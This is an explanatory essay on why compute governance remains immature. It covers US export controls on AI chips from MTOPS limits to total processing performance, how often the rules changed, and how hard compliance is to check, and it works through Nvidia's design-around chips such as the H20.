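# Why compute governance is still immature, and what its early side effects have taught policymakers

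## What is compute governance, and why was it called immature?

Compute governance is the use of computing power as a tool of AI policy. "Compute" means both the computing power needed to train and run AI systems and the hardware that supplies it. Governments practise compute governance when they track who has compute, provide it or restrict access to it. The best-known example is the set of US export controls that have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Governments have also funded supercomputers that academics can use, and some laws impose duties on developers who use more than a set amount of compute to train a model.

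Developers build an AI system from data, algorithms and compute. In training, computers run an algorithm over a lot of data and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions improve. Researchers count the arithmetic this takes in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Running the finished model, known as inference, takes far less arithmetic per answer. But a popular service answers millions of people, and by early 2024 inference took up most of the world's AI compute.

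An AI chip is a high-end data-centre processor made for AI work. The most common type, the graphics processing unit or GPU, was originally designed for drawing images. AI researchers adopted it around 2010 to 2012 because it sped up the training of neural networks, and developers now connect thousands of these chips in a single cluster. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) reported in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that the compute behind notable AI models had doubled about every six months, growing 350-million-fold in thirteen years. The amount of computing a dollar buys had doubled only about every two years. Most of the growth therefore came from companies spending more money on more chips, so hardware purchases are a good place for a government to look if it wants to know who can build the most capable models.

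### Why chips are easier to control than data or algorithms

Anyone who holds a dataset or a published algorithm can easily make a copy that works as well as the original. The US government learned this in the 1970s, when it tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. A chip, by contrast, is a physical object with finite capacity, so the computing power one user is using is unavailable to anyone else. Sastry and colleagues identified four properties that make compute governable.

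Large AI computing clusters are detectable because they use so much power and space. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Large clusters sit in buildings the size of several football fields, which need permits and a high-capacity grid connection. But an owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and a satellite photograph of the roof can't show which AI models are running inside.

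Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever has the chips can stop others from using them. A cloud provider, for example, can cut off a customer who rents them. Compute is also quantifiable, unlike human talent, another input to AI, which has no comparable unit. Inspectors can count chips, and each chip model has a measurable speed, memory and rate of communication with other chips.

The last property is a concentrated supply chain. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC held about 90 percent of the contract market for the most advanced chips. TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to print the finest circuit patterns, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Nvidia had more than 90 percent of the market for designing data-centre GPUs. Entering any of these markets takes many years and billions of dollars, so a government with influence over a few firms can affect supply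 worldwide.

Any large, expensive machine is detectable, excludable and quantifiable. The current concentration of supply could change, and a government that cuts off a customer gives that customer a reason to develop other suppliers.

Sastry and colleagues named three capacities that compute governance can strengthen for policymakers. Visibility is knowing who is developing and using advanced AI. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, for example, required companies to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 operations. Allocation is influencing who gets compute and for what, as the US government does through the National AI Research Resource, which gives academics access to computing they could not afford. Enforcement is the ability to prevent or respond to breaches of the rules. The examples of enforcement were more speculative. One was a chip that exchanges data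 at full speed with only a limited number of other chips, so that a buyer could use it for ordinary work but could not assemble a giant cluster. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the longer work, that no such chip existed.

### How an export control works

Export controls have produced more side effects that outsiders can study than any other form of compute governance. An export control requires a government licence before listed goods or technology go to certain places, users or uses, and is seldom an outright ban. According to the International Trade Administration's *U.S. Export Licenses*, about 95 percent of exported items need no licence.

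The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls on AI chips. Its guide for exporters lists the questions a seller has to answer: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

The seller first looks up the item on the Commerce Control List, which gives each kind of controlled product a classification number. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090. A country chart then shows whether products with that number need a licence for the destination. Until November 2026, advanced GPUs needed a licence for about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), and a new rule that month added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

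The buyer's identity can trigger a separate licence requirement. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that face extra licensing requirements. In October 2022 the bureau's head said at CNAS (2022), a Washington think tank, that BIS had tightened the restrictions on 28 Chinese supercomputing firms already on the list. BIS could also now add a firm if its government kept blocking American checks on how the goods were being used. A company headquartered in China also needs a licence for AI chips, wherever it wants them delivered.

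Finally, whether an item needs a licence can depend on its use. An item that would otherwise need no licence requires one if the seller knows it will help to make, for instance, chemical weapons. The November 2026 rule applies the same logic to computing. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, a seller now needs a licence for AI chips going to a data centre anywhere if the seller knows the centre will provide large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country.

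A seller who needs a licence and has no exception to rely on applies to BIS. Officials judge the application by a standard called the review policy, which depends on the type of application. When the first AI chip controls came out in October 2022, chipmakers could apply to sell to China, but senior officials told them to presume that the answer would be no, according to AJOT, a transport trade journal. Lawyers call this a presumption of denial, and in practice it is close to a ban. The alternative is case-by-case review, in which officials weigh each application on its merits.

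A government can therefore loosen a control substantially without taking anything off the list. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) did so that January for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips. To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip had to have a total processing performance (the US measure of computing power) below 21,000 and stay under a separate limit on memory speed. The seller had to certify, among other things, that shipments to China and Macau would not exceed half of what it had shipped to customers in the United States, and an independent US laboratory had to test samples before export. The change covered only buyers located in China or Macau, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in a third country still faced a presumption of denial for the same chips.

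BIS can also move very fast, because US law exempts these rules from the usual duty to publish a draft and invite comments. The January and November rules both took effect on the day they appeared, and the November rule allowed 60 days for comments afterwards. Acting this quickly gives buyers no time to stockpile, but it also means that the firms best placed to spot a side effect may have no formal chance to point it out until the rule is in force.

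### The claim of February 2024

On 14 February 2024, Sastry and colleagues wrote that compute governance was "still in its infancy" and that policymakers had limited experience in managing its unintended consequences. They made the claim in one sentence of a long introduction and did not measure anyone's experience, but the record at the time supports the claim. The US chip controls were sixteen months old, and BIS had revised them once. The reporting duty in Biden's executive order was under four months old, and no publicly known model had yet reached its general threshold. Several of the more ambitious ideas still needed basic research.

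Three months later, three Harvard Law School students gave a similar assessment. In *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024) described the practice as just emerging, with no settled answer to who would check how companies use their chips or how those inspectors would keep the information safe. They also noted an early complaint from an ally, France, whose AI Commission had said that the American order would entrench US dominance by slowing AI development abroad.

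Several of the nineteen people who wrote the February paper worked at OpenAI, and Heim and colleagues conceded that readers had reason to suspect a bias towards AI developers. That worry is fair for the policies they favoured, but it matters less for their remark that compute governance is in its infancy, because the remark weakens their own case for using compute to govern AI.

They warned of harms from both collecting information and deciding who may use compute. Monitoring what people run on their chips could expose their private lives, since so much of life now passes through computers. A regulator that holds details of training runs and data centres would attract spies, and a leak could show a rival how much it must spend to copy a model. Identity checks and licences could slow a part of the economy that has grown quickly without them, and a threshold that covers only the largest companies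 today will cover smaller ones as everyone's use of compute grows. Central control over such an important resource could also help incumbents capture their regulator, or help an authoritarian government entrench itself.

The remaining predictions were about how the controls could stop working. People cut off from chips would evade the rules by smuggling, buying chips just outside the limits or renting capacity in the cloud, all of which was already happening in early 2024. In the longer term, the controls would give China a stronger incentive to build a chip supply chain without American involvement. This decoupling, as analysts call it, would erode the supply chain concentration that the controls depend on.

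Algorithmic progress has a less visible effect. Each year developers need fewer operations to reach a given level of performance, and each operation costs less, so smaller clusters that no regulator monitors can produce abilities that once required a giant one. Sastry and colleagues replied that as long as more compute keeps buying more capability, only a few developers will have the best models. That argument holds if the aim is to govern developers at the frontier, but it is much weaker if the danger lies at a fixed level of ability, such as skill at designing a pathogen, because the cost of reaching any fixed level keeps falling. Some specialised models already need relatively little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than a hundredth of the training compute of GPT-4. To limit these dangers, Sastry and colleagues proposed five guardrails, including sparing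 consumer hardware and reviewing every control at least once a year.

### Three kinds of unintended consequence

An unintended consequence is an effect that the policymaker did not aim for, whether or not anyone foresaw it. Sastry and colleagues used the phrase more narrowly and treated evasion and decoupling as problems of feasibility. The wider sense is more useful for judging a control, because smuggling networks result from the rule just as chipmakers' lost sales do. Algorithmic progress counts only to the extent that a control provokes extra work on it, since most of it would have happened anyway. Sastry and colleagues doubted that this extra effort would be large, given how much developers already gain from saving compute.

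These effects sort into three kinds, according to who acts and why:

- **Harm to bystanders** falls on people whom the control was never meant to touch. They include the home firm that loses revenue, the buyer in a third country who waits months for a licence, and the cloud customer whose data an inspector sees.
- **Adaptation by the target** is what the restricted party does to get computing power anyway, or to manage with less of it. Smuggling, renting chips abroad and building a domestic chip industry all belong here.
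- **Retaliation** is a measure by which the target imposes a cost on the country behind the control. By February 2024 China had already restricted exports of raw materials that chipmakers need.

Adaptation and retaliation differ in purpose. Chinese firms were adapting when they stockpiled chipmaking equipment ahead of expected controls. Some measures serve both purposes. An order to stop buying American chips would shelter Chinese chipmakers and hurt the American seller. Different kinds of side effect also call for different remedies. An exemption can spare a bystander, but regulators usually respond to adaptation with another rule. BIS (2026), for example, presented its November rule as a way to stop companies from getting around the limits on shipments by using data centres in third countries.

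Officials foresaw several of these effects and went ahead. Nvidia warned in September 2022 that restrictions on its sales to China could affect hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. At a briefing the following month, officials admitted that allies had not promised similar measures (Lincoln Daily News, *U.S. aims to hobble China's chip industry with sweeping new export rules*). One said that without such measures, the controls would lose effect over time and might damage America's technological lead. In December 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo acknowledged to an audience that included chip executives that her controls were costing them revenue. "Such is life," she said, adding that national security mattered more than short-term sales (Fortune, 2023). Policymakers in 2024 thus had a fair idea of what some of the harmful effects would be, but much less evidence of how large they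 would become or how the people subject to the rules would respond to each new version.

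## In what ways is compute governance still immature at the end of 2026?

In December 2026, compute governance falls short of a mature policy field in six ways, some more than others. In a mature field, policymakers have tried a range of instruments, kept the rules stable and measured their effects. Officials can check compliance, companies can tell what the law requires, and other governments have agreed to similar rules. Officials now know a good deal about licensing chips but much less about the effects of that licensing.

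### What governments have tried

In 2024 Sastry and colleagues sketched twelve mechanisms for governing compute, four each for visibility, allocation and enforcement. They disagreed about which were desirable, so the list was never a programme for governments to carry out, but it is still a convenient way to gauge the range of possible mechanisms.

Several of the twelve depend on functions inside chips or data centres. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty mechanisms on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". A mechanism rated "currently deployable" has at least a working prototype, but governments may not be using it.

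Some newer measures come close to items on the list but don't match them. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require the Commerce Department to set up ways to verify where exported AI chips are (Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*). Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use (The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026)). Under the November 2026 US remote access rule on data centres abroad, BIS expects exporters to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks who owns its customers (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)).

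| Capacity | Mechanism | Status, December 2026 | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Estimating AI capabilities from public data on compute | In use; needs no rule | Outside researchers estimate the training compute of notable models |
| Visibility | Reporting of large training runs by developers and cloud providers | In force in part | EU duties start above 10^25 FLOP; the US federal reporting duty ended in January 2025 |
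| Visibility | International AI chip registry | Proposed, in national form only | Location checks in the Chip Security Act; Malaysia's planned disclosures |
| Visibility | Privacy-preserving workload monitoring | Only researched | Software can recognise AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but Ansari found no systematic test against users who disguise their work |
| Allocation | Steering compute to beneficial uses | Piloted (as of February 2024) | Publicly funded computing for academics in the US and UK |
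| Allocation | Redistributing compute between and within countries | In force, mainly as denial | US export controls; sharing with poorer countries was still an idea in February 2024 |
| Allocation | Changing the overall pace of AI progress | Only researched | Papers on chip production quotas and a government compute reserve |
| Allocation | Joint international AI project | Only researched | Papers on a "CERN for AI" |
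| Enforcement | Limits on chip-to-chip networking | Only researched | BIS asked for technical ideas in 2023; Ansari rates the on-chip version speculative |
| Enforcement | Remote enforcement through the chip | Only researched | Designs that need years of development |
| Enforcement | Multiparty control of training runs | Only researched | No prototype |
| Enforcement | Cloud access that depends on following rules ("digital norm enforcement") | In force in one narrow form | The remote access rule, which turns on where a customer has its headquarters |

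Half of the twelve exist only in research. Of the four in use at least in part, estimating capabilities from public data requires no government action, and two are forms of US export control. Reporting duties are the main exception. Ansari likewise describes export controls as the enforcement mechanism that governments have implemented most fully.

The experience so far also mostly concerns one country, China. US licence requirements reach well beyond it, and the arms-embargoed group includes Russia, Iran and North Korea, but the wider rules serve largely to keep chips and computing power from Chinese companies. When BIS extended the licence requirement to five more countries in November, it cited the risk of diversion and exempted qualifying buyers headquartered in the US, according to Morrison Foerster. Because China has its own chip industry and raw materials it can withhold, its reactions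 are a poor guide to how a small country, or an AI developer facing a limit at home, would respond to the same tool.

### How long the rules have lasted

The second table gives the time between each major rule's start and its next large change. The dates for the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 plan for licensing AI chips worldwide, come from Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* and Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Guidance* (2025). The Affiliates Rule, which covers more than compute, extends the restrictions on blacklisted companies to any foreign firm of which they own at least half. Its dates come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

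| Rule | Start | Next major change | Interval | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First AI chip controls | 7 October 2022 | 17 October 2023 | 12 months | BIS revised them |
| Revised chip controls | 17 October 2023 | 13 January 2025 | 15 months at most | BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule on top of them |
| Executive Order 14110 (reporting of training runs) | 30 October 2023 | January 2025 | About 15 months | Revoked |
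| AI Diffusion Rule | 13 January 2025 | 12 May 2025 | 4 months | BIS said it would not enforce the rule, three days before companies had to comply; it formally removed most of it on 19 November 2026 |
| Affiliates Rule | 30 September 2025 | 10 November 2025 | 41 days | Suspended, now until 10 January 2027 |
| Case-by-case review of H200 sales to China | January 2026 | None by early December 2026 | About 11 months so far | Nvidia has stopped selling the licensed chips |
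| Remote access rule | 19 November 2026 | None by 5 December 2026 | 16 days so far | Comments close on 19 January 2027 |

None of the five rules that have changed lasted much more than fifteen months, and the median is about a year. The regime has been steadier than the table suggests in one respect, because the requirement to get a licence before selling the most advanced chips to China has stood since October 2022. BIS left those older controls in place when it abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Mondaq. The list of other countries covered, the standard for judging applications and the treatment of rented computing keep changing. These details determine which bystanders a control affects and which workarounds are worth trying.

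Congress and the White House have also disagreed over chip exports to China. In January 2026 the administration said it would allow H200 sales to China in return for a 25 percent payment to the United States. That same month a House committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill that would ban exports to China of chips above a set level of power and let Congress block individual licences (Roll Call, *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*, 2026). By early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach three export control bills to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). The framework could therefore change again before companies finish commenting on the November rule.

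### Why short-lived rules leave little to measure

The effects of a chip control appear at very different speeds. Share prices move within hours, and a rival government can retaliate within days. Orders and shipments take months to adjust, while new data centres, chip designs and factories take years. If a rule lasts only 41 days, policymakers can observe only the fastest of these reactions. Chips a company has already bought also keep working, so even a strict new control takes time to affect its computing power.

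The AI Diffusion Rule produced even less evidence. BIS dropped it before anyone had to comply, so the strong objections from allies and companies concerned predicted harm. Observers could see how people prepared for the rule and lobbied against it, but not whether its limits on each country would have held back data centres or pushed buyers towards Chinese chips.

Companies also change their behaviour when they expect a rule to be reversed. A company that thinks BIS will extend the suspension of the Affiliates Rule has reason to wait before replacing suppliers, while one that expects the rule to return may replace them before it has to. Neither response shows what a permanent rule would do. BIS has public comments on the original rule, but it stated that it did not consider them when it extended the suspension (Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026)).

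It is also hard to separate the effects of rules that change at the same time. On a single day in November, BIS introduced a worldwide control on data centres that serve Chinese companies, required licences for five more countries, tightened the rules for chip factories and removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule. If AI chip imports fall in 2027 in Malaysia, one of those five countries, the cause could be the new licence requirement, the data centre control or Malaysia's own disclosure rules. Comparing Malaysia with a country that BIS left off the list would not settle the question, because BIS chose the five for their higher risk of diversion, so they already differed from other countries.

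When a rule changes abruptly, researchers can sometimes estimate its effect by comparing the days just before the announcement with the days just after. This works for share prices, but not for the growth of a rival chip industry, which was under way before any of these rules and is affected by many other things at the same time.

Judgements of the chip controls' overall results vary widely. Ansari cites one researcher who calls them "mostly successful" at slowing the spread of the best chips, despite documented re-exports through third countries. The same survey cites one author who places Chinese chipmaking generations behind in key areas and another who finds some Chinese chips approaching parity with recent Western designs. Judging the controls' effect also requires estimating where China would have stood without them.

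### Checking compliance

Measuring a rule's effects also depends on knowing whether people obeyed it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) assesses ten ways to check compliance that could be in place within about a year. It rates three as highly effective: inspecting a site in person, asking a buyer at short notice to send back particular chips, and timing a chip's replies to trusted servers to estimate its location. Export enforcers currently use only the first of these three.

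Inspections take a lot of staff time, and BIS has a small budget and outdated technology. The administration has requested $450 million for the bureau for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think that still wouldn't be enough. They favour using private auditors, but no system for accrediting them exists yet.

An inspector also needs to know what should be in the building. BIS's licence and shipping records show what a buyer has received over time, but not necessarily what it holds today, and the ordinary record-keeping rules do not require an inventory. Smugglers can also deceive inspectors. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors alleged that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro had set out dummy servers with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers in place of equipment already shipped to China. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during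 the inspection.

Rules based on training compute have a similar gap. Ansari found that the EU, US and UK approaches all relied on figures that developers reported, with no independent technical means of checking them.

### Unsettled law and reluctant allies

Companies have had trouble working out what the law requires. The AI Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations for eighteen months after BIS said it would not enforce it. During that time, according to Morrison Foerster, it was unclear whether the parts that restated earlier BIS guidance still applied. BIS had promised a replacement, but National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that it abandoned the old rule before the new one was ready.

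The remote access rule closed the gap but started a dispute over whether renting chips abroad to Chinese companies had been illegal since 2023. BIS had earlier advised that companies selling computing capacity as a service fell outside the export rules, and it had supported a bill to extend its powers (WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026)). BIS's announcement describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that agencies disagreed about issuing it.

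Agreement between countries is even weaker. Exports of ASML's most advanced machines are restricted, so the United States is not acting entirely alone. But one of the three bills in the defence package, the Match Act, would compel US allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Congress would have little need to compel the allies if they had already agreed to stop. Proposals for a chip treaty modelled on nuclear non-proliferation were still conceptual or in early negotiation when Ansari surveyed them in April 2026.

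The one understanding between Washington and Beijing that affects these controls has loosened them. BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule after a US–China trade agreement in 2025, and the current suspension ends on the same day as the extended trade arrangement. This may be sensible diplomacy, but whether a security rule is in force now depends on trade talks.

### Is four years of chip controls enough experience?

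"Infancy" is arguably the wrong word. BIS has been licensing advanced AI chips for four years, and the US has controlled exports of computing hardware for much longer, including powerful computers in the 1990s. The main statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, outlasted the AI Diffusion Rule. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes how export control law spread from chips to model weights and then to finished models. The last step came when a letter required one company to get a licence before transferring its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person. Morrison Foerster sees a clear trend towards wider controls since 2022, though it concedes that policy has not moved consistently in that direction. Ansari thinks even the short-lived Executive Order 14110 showed that a government could administer compute reporting.

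Frequent revision can also be a sign of learning. Sastry and colleagues included periodic review among the guardrails they proposed. Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* quotes BIS as writing in October 2023 that it was concerned about China renting computing power to get around the chip controls. The remote access rule acted on that concern, but only three years later.

Other changes had more to do with elections, lobbying and diplomacy than with any finding about what the rules had done. A new administration revoked the executive order and abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, and a trade deal halted the Affiliates Rule. An agency that goes through many such reversals can become very good at drafting and withdrawing rules without learning much about their consequences.

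The older experience is still useful for familiar problems. Officials have long dealt with smugglers, front companies and exporters who lose sales, and they can expect all three whenever they restrict a chip. They have far less experience regulating a data centre's customers, since the remote access rule is just over two weeks old and existing operators have until February 2027 to obtain licences. They have no experience with limits built into chips or joint control of training runs. The 2024 description is therefore out of date for chip export licensing, but it still fits most of the other mechanisms.

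## What happened when rules defined the controlled chip by a number?

Before it wrote rules for AI chips, the United States controlled computer exports by a single number. From August 1991 to April 2006, exporters rated each machine in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which they calculated from the design of its processors without running any program. A higher rating meant more raw power but not necessarily faster work on a particular task, as Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), explained in 1998 in *Export Controls*.

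### A limit that rose nearly a thousandfold

Exporters needed a licence to send computers rated above a set limit to countries such as China and Russia. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, report that the limit rose from 195 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) in 1992 to 1,500 in 1994 and 190,000 in 2002. By 2004 a new desktop computer scored between 6,000 and 12,000, which would have made it a controlled supercomputer ten years earlier. The Cray supercomputer that engineers used to design the F-22 fighter scored 958.

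Officials based each new limit on what computer companies expected to sell. In August 2000 they thought a machine of 26,000 MTOPS would be widely available early the next year, so they raised the limit for China, Russia and similar countries to 28,000. The law required the president to tell Congress about every potential military use of the computers that the higher limit would free from licensing. In *Export Controls* (2000), GAO found that the president's report covered only 22 of the 172 known military uses up to the new limit and failed to explain how any of those uses would affect American security.

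The sales forecasts were unreliable too. When the White House raised the limit to 190,000 MTOPS in January 2002, it named ten companies that would soon sell machines at about that level. GAO contacted all ten and found that only Unisys was making such a machine (*Export Controls*, 2002). The forecast had come from the computer industry, with no independent analysis behind it. GAO had raised a similar doubt about an earlier increase, concluding in testimony on *Export Controls* that China and Russia could not freely buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from other countries. Ordinary computers were catching up with the limit, but officials sometimes raised it before they reached it.

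The limit also applied to each machine separately, so a buyer could exceed it by linking uncontrolled computers into a cluster. By 2000, engineers had built clusters from ordinary parts that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit for a single machine. GAO therefore called the control system ineffective. It added that MTOPS did not reflect how quickly a computer fetched data from memory or how its parts were connected, so two machines with the same rating could perform very differently.

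Calling the limit "ineffective" was probably too strong, because it still made some military computing slower and more awkward, though nobody measured by how much. Officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build. A Defense Department analysis in October 2001 concluded that a cluster did not match a single high-performance computer. GAO itself criticised the 2002 increase in the limit because it removed controls on machines that countries of concern had struggled to build themselves.

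### The new formula of 2006

BIS replaced MTOPS in April 2006. By then the old formula was hard to calculate and gave credit for arithmetic on short numbers, which even cheap processors did quickly. This could overstate a machine's scientific ability by as much as a factor of two, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counted only arithmetic on numbers at least 64 binary digits (bits) long:

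*Adjusted peak performance = the sum, over all processors, of W × R*

Here R is the processor's peak rate in trillions of operations per second. W is 0.9 for a vector processor, which works on whole lists of numbers at once, and 0.3 for any other kind. BIS chose the weights because vector machines got much closer to their theoretical peak on the programs that mattered for national security. Exporters now needed a licence to send China a computer that scored above 0.75.

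The Bureau of Industry and Security had considered formulas that included the speed of memory or of the connections between processors, but rejected them because they were hard to define or required even more confidential data from manufacturers. According to the bureau's guide, *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), a rating for export control had to be easy to work out, independent of software, open to government audit and reducible to one number.

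The new formula left most of the clustering problem in place. Exporters added up all the processors in a machine if a specially designed network joined them, but counted only the fastest single computer in a cluster if the network was an ordinary commercial one. In two of the guide's examples, both using AMD Opteron processors of the same speed, a Cray XT3 with 1,024 processors scored about 1.6, more than twice the limit, while a cluster of four-processor servers joined by ordinary Ethernet cable scored 0.006, however many servers it had.

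BIS set the limit there partly because Chinese clusters built from commercial parts were already on the list of the world's 500 fastest computers. It could still withhold only the specialised machines. In *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), GAO again found that the president had not fully justified the change to Congress.

### October 2022: two limits, and chips that missed one of them

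The clustering problem returned with AI, because developers train large models on thousands of connected chips. In October 2022 BIS set out to restrict China's access to chips for military modernisation and surveillance, as it explained in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). This time its rule covered how fast chips exchange data as well as how fast they calculate. A chip needed a licence if its trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, came to 4,800 or more and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The 600-gigabyte figure comes from Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022).

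Nvidia's A100, then its main AI chip, scored 4,992 on arithmetic and exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so it needed a licence. By November 2022 Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which did AI arithmetic just as fast but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 followed in 2023, a version of the newer H100 with its data rate cut from 900 gigabytes per second to 400. Both were design-arounds, lawful products made to fall just under a control's limits.

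The control applied only to chips that exceeded both limits, so Nvidia could avoid it by staying under either one. It reduced link speed, the feature its customers could most easily do without. Engineers split training among many chips that must repeatedly exchange results, so a slow link can leave a chip waiting. Software can't make a chip calculate faster than its hardware allows, but engineers can write software that sends less data or sends it while the chip is calculating.

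A year later, BIS reported in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that some uncontrolled chips, which it did not name, had "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the controlled ones.

### October 2023: a new measure

The October 2023 revision removed the limit on link speed and kept the processing limit of 4,800. BIS renamed the processing measure total processing performance (TPP) and defined it more clearly. TPP is twice the number of multiply-accumulate steps a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length. The count is doubled because each step involves two operations, multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. AI training consists mostly of these steps.

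At 16 bits the H100 can perform about 495 trillion multiply-accumulates per second. Its TPP is therefore:

*2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832*

At 8 bits the chip works twice as fast, but each operation counts for half as much, so the TPP is the same. Nvidia's sales material often lists double the speed, which relies on skipping zeros in the data. The TPP calculation excludes that speedup.

TPP measures something quite different from the 2006 formula, which counted only 64-bit arithmetic. Scientific simulations, such as those of nuclear weapons, need that arithmetic, but AI models work well with much shorter numbers. Under the 2006 formula, any processor that could not do 64-bit arithmetic would have scored zero, however useful it was for training AI.

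BIS also wanted to stop buyers from replacing one large chip with several small ones, so it added performance density, a chip's TPP divided by the area of its silicon in square millimetres. If a manufacturer cut an H100 into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,958, below the limit of 4,800. But each would have a quarter of the silicon, so its density would remain about 19.4, far too high to avoid control.

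The revision created two tiers. The upper tier covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. Export Compliance Daily gives the limits for the lower tier, which a chip can enter in either of two ways:

- a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800, with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92
- a TPP of 1,600 or more, with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92

Chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 1,600 stayed outside both tiers. To fall below that threshold, a manufacturer would have to divide an H100 into ten smaller chips, and the buyer would then have to connect ten times as many chips.

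A seller could ship lower-tier chips to China under a licence exception if it notified BIS beforehand, while most applications to sell the strongest data-centre chips there still faced a presumption of denial.

### The H20

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, went on sale in 2024. It can perform 74 trillion 16-bit multiply-accumulates per second, so its TPP is:

*2 × 74 × 16 = 2,368*

The H20's TPP of 2,368 was 32 points below the lower tier's limit of 2,400, a margin of just over 1 percent. Because its TPP was above 1,600, the H20 also had to keep its performance density below 3.2 to stay out of that tier. Nvidia used the same 814-square-millimetre die as the H100 but disabled much of its arithmetic capacity. This lowered the TPP without changing the area, so the density fell to 2.9.

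The table compares the chips, using Nvidia's specifications. Link speeds are in gigabytes per second.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed | Density | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Controlled | Controlled |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Free: slow links | Controlled |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | Controlled | Controlled |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 19.4 | Free: slow links | Controlled |
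| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Free: low TPP | Free: low TPP and density |
| RTX 4090 (gaming card) | 5,285 | about 64 | 8.7 | Free: slow links | Controlled, but exportable after notice to BIS |

The rules no longer counted link speed, so the H20 has the full 900-gigabyte-per-second links that the H800 lacked. Neither tier limited memory, and the H20's memory is both faster than the H100's (4.0 terabytes per second against 3.35) and larger (96 gigabytes against 80).

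### Why fast memory helps more with running a model than with training it

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip fetches the model's weights from memory and does only two operations with each weight, a multiplication and an addition. If each weight takes up one byte, an H100 could do nearly 600 operations in the time it takes to fetch one weight. When it serves a single user, its arithmetic units are therefore idle almost all the time, and memory speed determines how fast the answer appears.

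For a model with 70 billion weights of one byte each, the H20 needs 17.5 milliseconds to read all the weights, so it can produce at most about 57 tokens per second for one user. The H100 needs about 21 milliseconds, which limits it to about 48 tokens per second. The H20 is almost a fifth faster than the H100 on this task, although it has only 15 percent of the H100's TPP.

During training, by contrast, the chip processes thousands of tokens each time it fetches a weight, so arithmetic speed becomes the bottleneck. A developer would need nearly seven H20s to match the arithmetic speed of one H100.

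The H20's advantage in running models has limits. A busy service can handle many users at once, using each weight for all of them before fetching the next. On the simple calculation above, the H20 reaches the limit of its arithmetic speed at around 37 users, while the H100 reaches its limit at nearly 300. Arithmetic speed also matters more when the model reads a long question, because the chip can process all the words together, as it does in training. But the chip must also keep a separate record of each user's conversation in memory and reread it for every new token, so fast memory still helps. In practice, how the two chips compare depends on the mix of work.

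BIS eventually began to use memory speed as a criterion for chips, having considered and rejected it for its computer formula twenty years earlier. When the US government began to require licences for the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia told investors that the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory speed or link speed. The January 2026 policy on the H200 set limits on both TPP and memory speed.

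### Buying before the rules change

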